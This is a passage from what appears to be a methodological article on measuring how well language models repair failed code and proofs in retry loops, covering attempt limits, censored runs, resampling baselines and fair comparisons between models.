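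*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) gives good evidence that problems differ this much. It tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming tasks in Python and Java, allowing up to ten repair attempts. Each model first wrote five programs per task. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the other four had passed than if all five had failed. Recovery had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of a task's first programs that passed, but only 0.31 with the share of tests that the failed program passed. Recovery therefore seems to depend more on whether the model can do the task at all than on how close the failed program came to passing.

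The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. After that attempt, the programs that eventually recovered were already 46 points ahead of those that never did.

Arimbur's results support the same conclusion. For a few HumanEval problems, all seven models failed on all four retries. But repeated failures don't always mean that a model can't solve a problem. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong results on one problem three times before solving it on the third retry.

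The second reason for the fall is that models repeat themselves. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, about 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed the same for ten attempts when the model saw only a critique of its latest version. When the model saw the full history of earlier versions, the figure was about 49%. The history didn't raise the recovery rate overall, and on competition-level problems it lowered the rate by 7.5 points.

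In some repair loops, a model that repeats a program once will keep repeating it until the attempts run out. Arimbur's repair prompt contains the problem, the latest program and its error message, and the models always produce their most likely output. If a model returns the program it was just shown, the next prompt is identical to the last one, so the remaining retries will yield the same failed program, barring small variations in the service that runs the model.

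A model can be stuck without repeating itself word for word, so a check for identical programs can miss it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten versions of a program for one of Zhang and Kothari's problems. All ten were too slow, and nine passed exactly 99.56% of the tests.

Finally, the repair loop may change partway through a run. The repair agent in *FormalRTL* uses GPT-4.1 for the first five iterations and then switches to GPT-5. If the per-retry rate rises after the fifth iteration, the stronger model is probably the reason, so a published curve should mark the switch.

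An experimenter can distinguish mixed difficulty from a real decline by drawing several first attempts per problem, as *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* did, and calculating the per-retry rates separately for problems the model sometimes solves on the first attempt and problems it never does. If the rates are steady within each group, the overall decline comes from mixed difficulty. If they also fall within the groups, the model may be getting stuck, though differences in difficulty within each group could also explain the fall.

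### How much a longer loop adds

Kiecker and colleagues tested whether three repair attempts are enough, since many tools use a limit of three or five with no stated reason. They ran six set-ups for writing code, writing tests and translating programs, each with three models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini) and up to ten repairs. In every set-up, the share of completed tasks rose steeply and then flattened. They conclude that the first three or four repairs produce the vast majority of the gain and that improvements drop to near zero after the fifth to seventh.

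They publish the average percentage by which each repair step raised the share of completed tasks. These figures aren't repair rates, but compounding them gives the fraction of the total gain each set-up had reached by a given step, which is C_1, C_3 or C_5 divided by C_10. The results are rough because the published figures are averages over three models.

| Set-up | After 1 repair | After 3 | After 5 |
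|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, writing tests | 30% | 77% | 94% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 45% | 67% | 82% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 63% | 94% | 96% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 74% | 91% | 97% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only in the feedback | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| LDB, translating programs | 86% | 96% | 99% |

For four of the six, a limit of three loses less than a tenth of the repairs. For INTERVENOR, a tool in which one agent explains the error and another rewrites the code, it loses a third. That is at most about seven of HumanEval's 164 problems per model, and Kiecker and colleagues didn't repeat every run, but it makes a large difference to the correction rate.

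They also found that the shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. A limit that works for one loop may therefore be too low for another, even with the same model. They ask researchers to report and justify the limit they use.

A short limit can also favour one kind of model. Zhang and Kothari collected the 32 problems that their models had failed most often. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over the ten iterations, while the other two often levelled off after one or two. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 on a single attempt, but with its best settings it solved 22 within ten. A study with a limit of one or two retries would have missed much of the difference between the two kinds of model.

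In some settings, models make almost all their successful repairs on the first retry. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on writing configuration files that set up cloud servers, storage and access rights. GPT-4o had up to four attempts at each of 186 tasks and received error messages between attempts. It passed 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used all four attempts on 16%. Its final accuracy was 84.4%, so the third and fourth attempts together solved only two or three tasks.

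Without the retry loop, the same agent solved 70.4% of the tasks. If its first attempts in the loop were equally good, the first retry repaired a little over 40% of the failures, and the next two repaired two or three of the roughly 31 remaining failures.

Problems with the benchmark account for much of the second hump. Of the 29 tasks that stayed unsolved, 14 failed a final check against a written policy. GPT-4o passed 11 of the 14 once it could read the policy, which often required a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Jouini attributes the other three failures to faults in the checks. More retries would have helped little on these 14 tasks, so a curve that flattens early may reflect missing information or broken tests as well as the model's limits. Telling these causes apart requires reading a sample of the unsolved tasks.

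### Runs that end before the limit

Some runs stop early without a solution because the program crashes, the provider refuses further requests or the run uses up its token budget. How the experimenter counts these *cut-off runs* can change the correction rate considerably.

When a run ends before the attempt limit, the experimenter should first decide whether the cause belongs to the system or only to the experiment. A run that exhausts its token budget is a failure if users will have the same budget, since it would also fail in use. A run in which the agent gives up is also a failure. If a provider's outage interrupts a run, the experimenter should resume it from the last graded attempt. When that is impossible, the result of the missing retries is unknown.

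Suppose a model has 100 initial failures and a limit of two retries. It solves 40 on the first retry. An outage then cuts off 20 of the 60 unsolved runs, and the model solves 10 of the remaining 40 on the second retry.

| Treatment of the 20 cut-off runs | Calculation | C_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Drop them | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 1 − (60/100)(30/40) | 55% |

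Counting the 20 cut-off runs as failures assumes that the second retry would have solved none of them, although it solved a quarter of the others. Dropping them is worse because all 20 failed the first retry, so removing them raises the first-retry rate from 40 of 100 to 40 of 80. Only unsolved runs can be cut off, so dropping them removes only failures. Dixit's study dropped runs with timeouts and tool errors to focus on faulty reasoning, so its correction rates may be too high.

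The third method comes from medicine, where researchers often lose track of patients before a study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain how the *Kaplan–Meier estimate* uses each patient's data for as long as the patient is observed. It uses the patients still under observation in each period to calculate the chance of getting through that period without the event being studied, then multiplies these chances. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* lists hospital discharge and recovery from an infection among the possible events, and the repair of a failed answer fits just as well.

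In a retry loop, the estimate comes from the product formula for C_K, with each r_k calculated only from the runs that made that retry. The 20 cut-off runs count toward r_1 but not r_2. This amounts to assuming that the second retry would have repaired a quarter of them, or five, which gives 55 repairs in 100.

The method also works when runs have different limits by design. If a budget allows four retries for half of the problems and two for the rest, all the problems contribute to r_1 and r_2, but only the first half contributes to r_3 and r_4. The experimenter has to assign the limits at random, or at least without regard to difficulty.

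The estimate fails when the cut-off runs had a better or worse chance of success than the others. Clark and colleagues call this informative censoring and give the example of a patient who leaves a trial because of worsening health. The same thing happens in a retry loop when an experimenter stops runs that look hopeless, such as those that keep returning the same program. If none of the 20 cut-off runs could have succeeded, the true rate is 50% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 55% is too high. A time limit can unintentionally have the same effect, because hard problems tend to produce long answers.

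Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part IV*, suggest working out the best and worst cases. In the example, the second retry could have solved between none and all of the 20 runs, so the correction rate lies between 50% and 70%. This range requires no assumption about why the runs ended. If it is too wide to be useful, too many runs were cut off. They also mention fixing a rule in advance, as in a review of nicotine replacement trials that counted everyone who dropped out as still smoking. The equivalent for a retry loop is to count every cut-off run as a failure, which gives the lowest possible rate. Whatever the method, they ask researchers to report when and why people dropped out.

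When the log shows which runs were likely to be cut off, a weighted estimate can correct part of the error. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a common method called inverse probability of censoring weighting, which gives more weight to cases that stayed in the study when similar ones left. Suppose that 30 of the 60 unsolved runs in the example had long answers and 30 had short ones, and that all 20 cut-off runs were long. The second retry solves one of the 10 remaining long runs and nine of the 30 short ones. Each remaining long run counts as three because only 10 of the 30 remain, so the weighted number of repairs is 3 + 9 = 12 of 60, or 20%. The correction rate becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%. This works only if answer length accounts for the difference between the runs that were cut off and those that continued.

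Even without cut-off runs, the end of the curve is based on few problems. Llama 3.3's fourth-retry rate is one success in 12. Clark and colleagues note that confidence limits are often wide at the tail of a survival curve and suggest ending the plot early. Printing the number of runs still going at each retry lets readers judge how reliable the end of the curve is.

### Counting attempts to a solution

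The average number of retries among repaired problems is a flawed measure of how quickly a model repairs its mistakes, because it favors models that repair only the easy ones. It also tends to rise with the attempt limit, because a higher limit adds problems that took more retries to solve. Llama 3.3's average on HumanEval rises from one retry with a limit of one to 1.65 with a limit of four, even though the model solves six more problems with the higher limit.

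The table compares this average with two measures that include the unsolved problems. All three come from Arimbur's counts and cover only initial failures.

| Model | Correction rate after 4 retries | Average retries, repaired problems only | Median, unsolved counted as 5 | Average, unsolved counted as 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7% | 1.13 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6% | 1.68 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
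| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 1.65 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.0% | 1.63 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 1.56 | 5 | 6.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the second-fastest of the five models when only repaired problems are counted, although it left 38 of its 54 failures unsolved. It ranks last on both of the other measures, tied with Qwen3 on the median.

A published average should state which tasks it covers. Jouini gives GPT-4o's average as 1.3 attempts. If 16% of the tasks used four attempts and the rest used at least one, the average over all tasks would be at least 1.48, so the published figure probably leaves out the failures.

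The median in the table follows Zhang and Kothari, who give every unsolved problem a score one higher than the limit and take the median of all the scores. The exact penalty hardly matters, since any score above the limit ranks an unsolved problem behind every solved one. The median can differ between runs with equal success rates. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 62.5% of the 32 hard problems under each of six sampling settings, but its median number of iterations ranged from 4 to 9.

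Zhang and Kothari include problems solved on the first attempt in their median, which suits a set that the models nearly always fail. On HumanEval, every one of Arimbur's models would have a median of one, because each solved more than half of the problems on the first attempt. Taking the median over only the initial failures avoids this. But when a model repairs fewer than half of its failures, the typical failure stays unsolved, so the median can't distinguish Qwen3's correction rate of 40.0% from Llama 3.1 8B's 29.6%.

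*FormalRTL* averages iterations over all runs and counts each failed run as twice the limit. Its agent gets up to 20 debugging iterations to make a chip module match a reference program, so a failed run counts as 40. This keeps failures in the average, but the penalty can dominate it. For one adder, the average over 20 runs was 16.0 iterations. Six runs failed and contributed 12.0 of that, so three quarters of the reported average comes from an arbitrary penalty.

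The size of the charge can also change which of two modules looks harder. The next table compares two multipliers from the same experiment, with 20 runs each. One multiplies 16-bit numbers, and the other multiplies 8-bit numbers over several clock cycles.

| | 16-bit multiplier | 8-bit multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first attempt | 3 | 12 |
| Initial failures repaired | 16 of 17 | 4 of 8 |
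| Average over all runs, failures counted as 40 | 7.30 | 9.65 |
| Average over all runs, failures counted as 20 | 6.30 | 5.65 |
| Average over initial failures, failures counted as 40 | 8.6 | 24.1 |
| Average over initial failures, failures counted as 20 | 7.4 | 14.1 |

The 8-bit multiplier seems to need more work than the other design if each unrepaired run counts as 40, but less if it counts as 20. The order changes because *FormalRTL* averages over all runs and counts immediate successes as zero. The 8-bit multiplier's 12 immediate successes therefore lower its average and obscure its poor repair record. Among initial failures alone, it is clearly harder to fix with either value.

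These measures can all be computed from the correction curve, so a paper that prints the curve can omit them. A single number is still useful for a summary, and the median over initial failures depends least on arbitrary choices.

### Fixing the limit in advance

Anyone who has seen two correction curves can choose the limit that suits their argument. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout have these correction rates:

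| | After 1 retry | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3% | 46.4% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.5% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% |

Llama 3.3 is ahead after one, three and four retries, and Scout is ahead after two. A researcher who favoured Scout could set the limit at two and justify it by correctly saying that most of the gains come in the first two retries. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, which makes the choice of limit riskier, because chance will often put the preferred model ahead at some limit.

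Clark and colleagues warn against a similar practice in medicine, where researchers divide patients into groups at whichever value of a measurement gives the most significant result. They advise choosing the cutoff beforehand, preferably one with an established clinical meaning. For a retry loop, the natural choice is the number of retries that users would pay for or wait for.

A pilot study can also set the limit if its problems are different from those in the main experiment. In Zhang and Kothari's pilot, DeepSeek-R1's success rate stopped rising after the eighth iteration, so they set the limit two iterations later as a margin. But the ten pilot problems came from the 32 in the main experiment, and DeepSeek-R1 was one of the four models compared, so the limit may suit that model better than the others. The harm is probably slight, because the exact limit changes the result very little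 once the success rate has levelled off. A limit set while the rate was still rising steeply would have been much harder to defend.

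## Telling repair apart from a fresh try

A model that repairs nothing can still have a positive correction rate. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can fail a problem once and solve it the next time without learning anything in between. For example, R1-1.5B's correction rate of about 98% on base-7 additions came entirely from fresh attempts made without access to its failed answers.

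Some first failures are bad luck, and a retry loop gets credit for solving them whether or not its feedback helps. The loop shows repair only if it solves more of the failures than fresh tries would.

### The resampling baseline

The correction rate that fresh tries reach is the *resampling baseline*. It follows from *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is right, averaged over all the problems. A model with one first attempt and K fresh retries makes K + 1 independent attempts, so it should solve pass@1 of the problems at once and pass@(K + 1) of them in the end. Putting these in place of A_0 and A_K in the formula for the correction rate gives the baseline:

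B_K = (pass@(K + 1) − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1)

The baseline from fresh retries can be high. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Mark Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval and reported that a model solved 28.8% of the benchmark's problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The formula would count about 58% of the initial failures as corrected after 99 fresh retries.

Suppose a model is given 50 problems that it solves 80% of the time and 50 that it solves 10% of the time. On average, it will fail 55 of the 100 on the first attempt.

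| Chance of success per attempt | Expected first failures | Solved by one fresh retry | Solved by four fresh retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 10% | 45 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| All 100 problems | 55 | 12.5 (23%) | 25.5 (46%) |

If a loop with feedback corrects 60% of these failures in four retries, fresh tries would have corrected 46% by luck alone. Only the other 14 points, the *excess* over the baseline (C_K − B_K), are evidence of repair. The excess is negative when the loop does worse than starting over.

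The baseline has to come from each problem's own chance of success, not from the model's overall accuracy. The model in the example is right 45% of the time, but a fresh retry solves only 23% of its failures, because most of them are hard problems. Four fresh retries solve 46% of the failures, whereas a baseline calculated from overall accuracy would be 91%. A loop that repaired 60% would do better than the fresh retries, but would seem to do harm when compared with the 91% baseline.

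### Estimating pass@k from samples

Nobody knows these chances exactly, so an experimenter has to estimate them by sampling each problem several times. If c of n samples are right, the standard estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only wrong answers. Averaging the estimate over all problems gives pass@k for the whole set. The baseline after K retries requires at least K + 1 samples per problem.

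A more obvious method is to put the observed success rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that this consistently underestimates pass@k. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. With two samples, the obvious method gives 0% when both are wrong, 75% when one is right and 100% when both are right, which averages 62.5% over repeated trials. The standard estimate gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%. It is right on average for any n because each group of k independent samples has a (1 − p)^k chance of being all wrong, and the estimate averages over every such group.

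The samples have to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises treating the test cases of a single submission as the n samples. Counting the attempts in a retry loop as samples would break the same assumption, because each retry depends on the failure before it.

The estimator can show how much of a published gain might be luck. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol try to repair 12 broken proofs written for the proof checker Isabelle, with three runs per proof. A repair counted only if it left the theorem and other protected text unchanged. The model succeeded in 22 of 36 runs with a single request, and in 31 when it had up to four attempts and Isabelle's error messages.

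They publish the number of single-request successes for each proof, which is enough to estimate pass@k for up to three attempts:

| Single-request successes | Proofs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 12 | 61% | 75% | 83% |

Three independent requests should therefore succeed in about 83% of runs, or 30 of 36, and the loop succeeded in 31, using up to four requests. Luck could account for nearly all of the gain. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three samples per proof. The best sign of repair is a proof about renaming rules, which the model never fixed with a single request but fixed in two of three runs of the loop. It never fixed this proof in a version of the loop that let it edit only the proof body. Woodcock and colleagues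 say that their experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra attempts from that of feedback, and that the loop mostly made the model more consistent on proofs it could already repair.

### Fresh tries from the same failures

A more direct way to measure the baseline is to save the failed first attempts and continue from each one twice, once with feedback and once with fresh tries. Both arms start from the same failures, so bad luck on the first attempt helps them equally. They should also share the same model, retry limit, temperature (which controls how random the output is) and wording of the retry request.

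In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this design to test 12 models on 81 optimisation tasks, such as cutting stock with little waste. The model had to write a program that solved the task by a prescribed method, and a judge model read the code to check that it did. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. In one arm, the model started again from the original task. In the other, it read the failed program, the program's output and the judge's reasons, then wrote itself advice. It could see the failed program and the advice when it made the next attempt.

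| Retries | Solved with reflection | Solved by fresh tries | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 of 119 (79%) | 67 of 119 (56%) | 23 points |
| 2 | 110 of 119 (92%) | 83 of 119 (70%) | 23 points |
| 9 | 117 of 119 (98%) | 110 of 119 (92%) | 6 points |

Fresh tries account for 56 points of the 79% correction rate after one retry, which leaves an excess of 23 points as evidence of repair. By the ninth retry, only two failures remained unsolved with reflection, and fresh tries had nearly caught up. The excess, like the correction rate, therefore depends on the number of retries, and a long attempt limit can hide a real advantage of reflection.

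Much of reflection's early advantage over fresh attempts comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and a single rule. The tasks allow a program to call its answer optimal only if it has proved that no better answer exists. The judge rejected 96 attempts for breaking this rule, 92 of them by Sonnet 5. On one task, Sonnet 5 made this mistake in all ten fresh attempts, but with reflection it read the judge's objection and fixed the program on the next attempt. If such programs count as correct when their answers are otherwise good enough, reflection's lead after one retry falls from 27 problems to 8.

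The 27 problems are still evidence of repair, since the task description stated the rule and fresh tries kept missing it. But they mostly show that a model can act on feedback that identifies the mistake. When a program's answer wasn't good enough, the model was told only that it had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. When the judge rejected a program's method and explained why, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44. The experiment also can't show whether the feedback or the old program helped, because the model received both.

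Cheng and colleagues also report that 66% of all retries succeeded with reflection and 39% without. These percentages are harder to interpret than the figures in the table because they cover different mixes of problems. A problem the model keeps failing can add as many as nine failed retries to the total, and more of these problems remained in the arm without reflection.

The excess is much smaller in *Detection Is Not Enough*, which tested the older and weaker LLaMA-2-7B-chat on school-level maths. Retrying with a diagnosis solved 18.5% of the 1,068 failures, and retrying without one solved 15.1%. The difference is about 36 problems and is unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.010). Still, retrying without a diagnosis achieved more than four fifths of the correction rate measured with one.

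The paper explains this by looking at where the failed solutions went wrong. About two thirds of them contain no false equation, typically because the model chose a wrong plan and carried it out correctly. In about half of the others, the very first step is false. At most 16% of the failures therefore have a correct beginning that a repair could keep. Repairing the rest means solving the whole problem again. The model is also less likely to succeed on a retry than on a first attempt, because it has just failed these problems. Its first attempts were right on 27.8% of the test questions, compared with 15.1% for retries without a diagnosis.

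### Feedback about the wrong failure

If retries succeed more often than fresh tries, something in the retry prompt helped, but the model may not have used the information about its own mistake. Aphale and Singh tested this on their simulated robot arm by changing what the model received after the same 252 failures. All figures are for five retries.

| What the model receives | Failures recovered | What the condition tests |
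|---|---|---|
| An instruction chosen for its own failure | 85.3% | The full feedback method |
| The original request again | 68.3% | How much extra tries achieve alone |
| Instructions chosen for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% | Whether the feedback has to match the failure |
| One fixed instruction per task | 86.1% | Whether the feedback has to change from retry to retry |
| The rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% | Whether any additional text helps |
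| Its failed program and the matching instructions, with a request to edit | 21.4% | Whether to edit the old program or write a new one |

Feedback raised the recovery rate 17.1 points above that of fresh tries (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 24.2). But instructions meant for a different failure, such as how to grasp a cube when the program had dropped it, worked just as well as the right diagnosis. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.3 points in favour of the wrong feedback to 4.8 points in favour of the right one, so matching the feedback to the failure could still have a modest benefit.

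The likeliest explanation is that the instructions are good general advice about the task. Repeating rules that the model already had did not help, so the content of the advice matters and the additional length doesn't. In that case the advice should work before any failure, and Aphale and Singh tested this on 700 new scenes. With the fixed instruction in the first prompt, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After five retries, the model had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% when the instructions came only after failures. (The guided first prompt also had a longer closing request, which may have contributed.)

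Feedback can contain general advice that would have helped on the first attempt. The resampling baseline can't detect this problem. Fresh tries lack the advice, so its benefit appears as improvement over the baseline even if the model hasn't repaired a specific error. Mismatched feedback controls for this by supplying the general advice without the diagnosis.

About 19% of the first programs worked. If every task had the same 19% chance of success, five fresh tries would recover 65% of the failures, close to the measured baseline of 68.3%. Most failures in this experiment seem to be on tasks that the model could do but usually didn't, so another attempt could often succeed by luck.

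Editing scored 47 points below the baseline. The model would have done far better by discarding its program and writing a new one, but without the baseline, 21.4% would look like a modest ability to repair. Editing led to smaller changes than writing a new program, so the model may have been stuck with a bad start. Aphale and Singh can't be sure, because the editing prompt both showed the old program and asked for a revision.

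Feedback can do harm even when the correction rate is high. In a task where the arm had to pick up a nut by its rim, the standard advice was to grasp objects at the centre. The model recovered 82.5% of its failures with this advice and 97.5% without it. Fresh tries can also recover so many failures that feedback has no room to improve on them. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B recovered 52 of 55 failures on the stacking task with feedback, and the same 52 with fresh tries. The three remaining failures are too few to show whether the feedback was useful.

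The wording of the retry prompt also affects the baseline. Aphale and Singh's earlier experiments used a prompt that told the model to follow a repair plan, even in the arm that had no plan. This could have put fresh tries at a disadvantage, so they repeated the main comparisons with neutral wording.

### Matching by attempts or by tokens

So far, the comparisons have given both methods the same number of attempts, which ignores the extra compute that a repair attempt often takes. To make a repair, the model has to read its failed program and the error message, and it may write a diagnosis before it writes any code.

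In the example with 100 problems, suppose that a repair attempt uses 2.5 times as many tokens as a fresh try (tokens are the word fragments by which providers usually charge). Four repair attempts then use as many tokens as ten fresh tries. The loop repairs 60% of the failures in four attempts, which is more than the 46% that four fresh tries solve but less than the 71% that ten fresh tries solve with the same number of tokens.

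In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues made comparison with fresh samples central to the study of repair. They had a model write several programs for each task, explain what was wrong with each failed program and rewrite it. They then compared the results with those from the same total number of independent programs. On 300 tasks from APPS, a set of coding challenges, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many first programs and repaired each only once. With 10 first programs and one repair each, it solved 5% more tasks than with 20 independent programs, but with two first programs and 10 repairs each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22.

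They also found that repairs and fresh tries both succeed more often on easier tasks. GPT-3.5's repairs worked 13.7% of the time on introductory tasks and 1.5% of the time on competition-level tasks. Yet repair's largest gain over independent samples, up to 34%, came on the competition-level tasks. A high correction rate on easy problems may therefore be weaker evidence of repair ability than a low one on hard problems, because fresh tries also succeed more often on easy problems.

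Counting programs leaves out the tokens the model uses for explanations, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis counting all the tokens it wrote. The main trends stayed the same. Repair looked somewhat less useful when they had the model work through one program and its repairs before starting another, as a user in a chat might.

These results are for models from 2023, and the excess can be much larger for newer ones. In Yen and colleagues' experiment on HumanEval Pro, showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 the failed tests more than doubled the share of tasks it solved within five attempts. Differences in compute are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

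Matching token use can also favour repair, since a method that succeeds sooner needs fewer attempts. Aphale and Singh replayed their recorded runs with a fixed token budget and stopped each run when the next call might not fit. With their feedback, the excess was still 15.9 points at 2,000 tokens per problem and 14.7 points at 5,000. In *DecompGym*, however, reflection raised token use for nine of the 11 models with comparable counts. With reflection, GPT-6 Luna used about 27% more tokens and solved 75 of the 81 tasks after two retries, one fewer than with fresh tries.

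It is better to compare repair with fresh tries at an equal number of attempts when each test is slow or expensive, as when a robot has to carry out the program, and at an equal number of tokens when testing is cheap and the model's output accounts for most of the cost. Logging the tokens used by each attempt allows both comparisons.

### Changing two things at once

Arimbur compared repair with resampling on HumanEval, with up to five attempts per problem for each method:

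| Model | Final accuracy, repair | Tokens | Final accuracy, resampling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Repair was more accurate than resampling for two models, less accurate for one and equally accurate for one. But the repair runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely output, while the resampling runs used 0.8. Any difference in accuracy could come from the feedback, the temperature or both. Arimbur acknowledges this and suggests adding a third arm, with feedback at a higher temperature, to separate the two effects.

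The two methods couldn't both have run at temperature 0, because fresh tries at that setting give nearly the same answer every time and the baseline would be close to zero. Even against that baseline, a success with feedback might not be a repair, since adding an error message changes the prompt, which can lead the model to a different program even if the message is useless. Mismatched feedback is therefore a better control at temperature 0 than a repeated prompt.

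Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling, by 11% to 54%, but this is probably because the two methods had different stopping rules. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling apparently drew all five programs for every problem. For Qwen3, repair generated 225 programs at roughly 450 tokens each, and resampling generated 820 at roughly 270 each. If resampling had also stopped at the first pass, and had failed about 20 problems on the first try as the repair run did, it would have needed at most 244 programs and about 66,000 tokens, well below the 102,000 that repair used.

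The differences in accuracy are also small. Llama 3.3's lead with repair is four problems, which is smaller than the variation in its first-attempt accuracy between runs.

### Problems chosen because a model failed them

Luck also affects the score when researchers pick the problems that a model failed and test it on them again from the beginning. The score will rise even if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it happens because extreme results are partly due to chance, and the chance part doesn't repeat. In the example with 100 problems, the model scored 0% on the 55 it first failed, but it would solve 23% of them on a second run without feedback.

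Zhang and Kothari chose their 32 problems this way, from 450 that each of their four models had tried once in Python and once in Java. To test feedback, they reran the 32 from the first prompt and compared the share solved with that from the original single attempts.

DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in either language, although it had solved over 80% of the full set. These problems were selected partly because it had failed them, so the zero probably understates its chances on a new attempt. In the new runs, the first iteration was a fresh try without feedback, and any problem solved there counted towards the gain. The selection used eight attempts per problem, two from each model, which makes it more likely that the problems were hard but doesn't rule out luck.

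Zhang and Kothari also changed the settings between the runs for the three models that allowed it. They raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered top-p, which limits the model to its more likely words, from 0.95 to 0.3. This probably had a smaller effect. At close to the original settings (a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.9), DeepSeek-R1's loop still solved 18 of the 32 problems, compared with 22 at the new settings.

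Some of the gain surely comes from feedback. In one case, o4-mini's program failed on one input, and the next version checked more candidate answers and handled that input correctly. A second failure led to another extension, and the third version passed every test. But the size of the gain is uncertain. A sound correction rate would leave out the original attempts and divide by the number of problems the model failed on the first iteration of the new run. A comparison arm with ten fresh tries on the same problems would then show how much of that rate is repair.

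Aphale and Singh also worked with problems that a model had already failed, so regression to the mean raised their correction rates too. This doesn't distort their main comparison, because it raises the rates in the feedback arm and the fresh arm equally.

### When the cause doesn't matter

A lucky solution is as good as a clever one for a user who has a reliable grader, intends to use the same loop on similar problems and only wants to know how many it will solve. That user can estimate the number from the correction rate and the final accuracy, without any baseline. For example, a user of the *DecompGym* agents who could wait for ten attempts would have 970 of 972 tasks solved with reflection and 963 without it, and might reasonably not care which method was used.

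The reply fails once the user can change the loop. Aphale and Singh calculated the tokens used per solved scene, including tokens spent on scenes that stayed unsolved. Fresh tries used 3,623, feedback after each failure used 2,578, and the fixed instruction in the first prompt used 2,087. Someone who saw only that feedback recovered 87% of the failures would keep the feedback system, but the controls suggest that the fixed instruction is simpler, uses fewer tokens, and solves at least as many scenes.

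Correction rate alone is also an unreliable way to compare how well models repair their failures. Raising a model's temperature can make it fail problems that it normally solves, and fresh tries will solve many of these. Its correction rate may then rise even though the model has become less reliable and no better at repair.

Without a grader to pick out the right answer, the user gains nothing from fresh tries. In the example with 100 problems, five fresh answers include a right one for 70% of the problems, but the fifth answer alone is right only 45% of the time, the same as the first.

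## Comparing models or methods whose failures differ

A model's correction rate covers only the problems it initially failed. Two models evaluated on the same benchmark therefore try to repair different sets of problems, and the stronger model's set is usually harder because that model has already solved most of the easy problems.

Suppose two models are equally good at repair. Each repairs 80% of its easy failures and 20% of its hard ones.

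| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy failures repaired | 24 of 30 | 4 of 5 |
| Hard failures repaired | 6 of 30 | 5 of 25 |
| Correction rate | 30 of 60 (50%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The gap of 20 points comes entirely from the mix of failures.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports such a gap on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model reviewed its own wrong solutions once, without outside feedback, and also sorted its errors by type.

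| Model | First-attempt accuracy | Correction rate | 95% interval | Share of errors that were calculation slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6% to 35% | 22% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22% to 37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20% to 34% | 62% |

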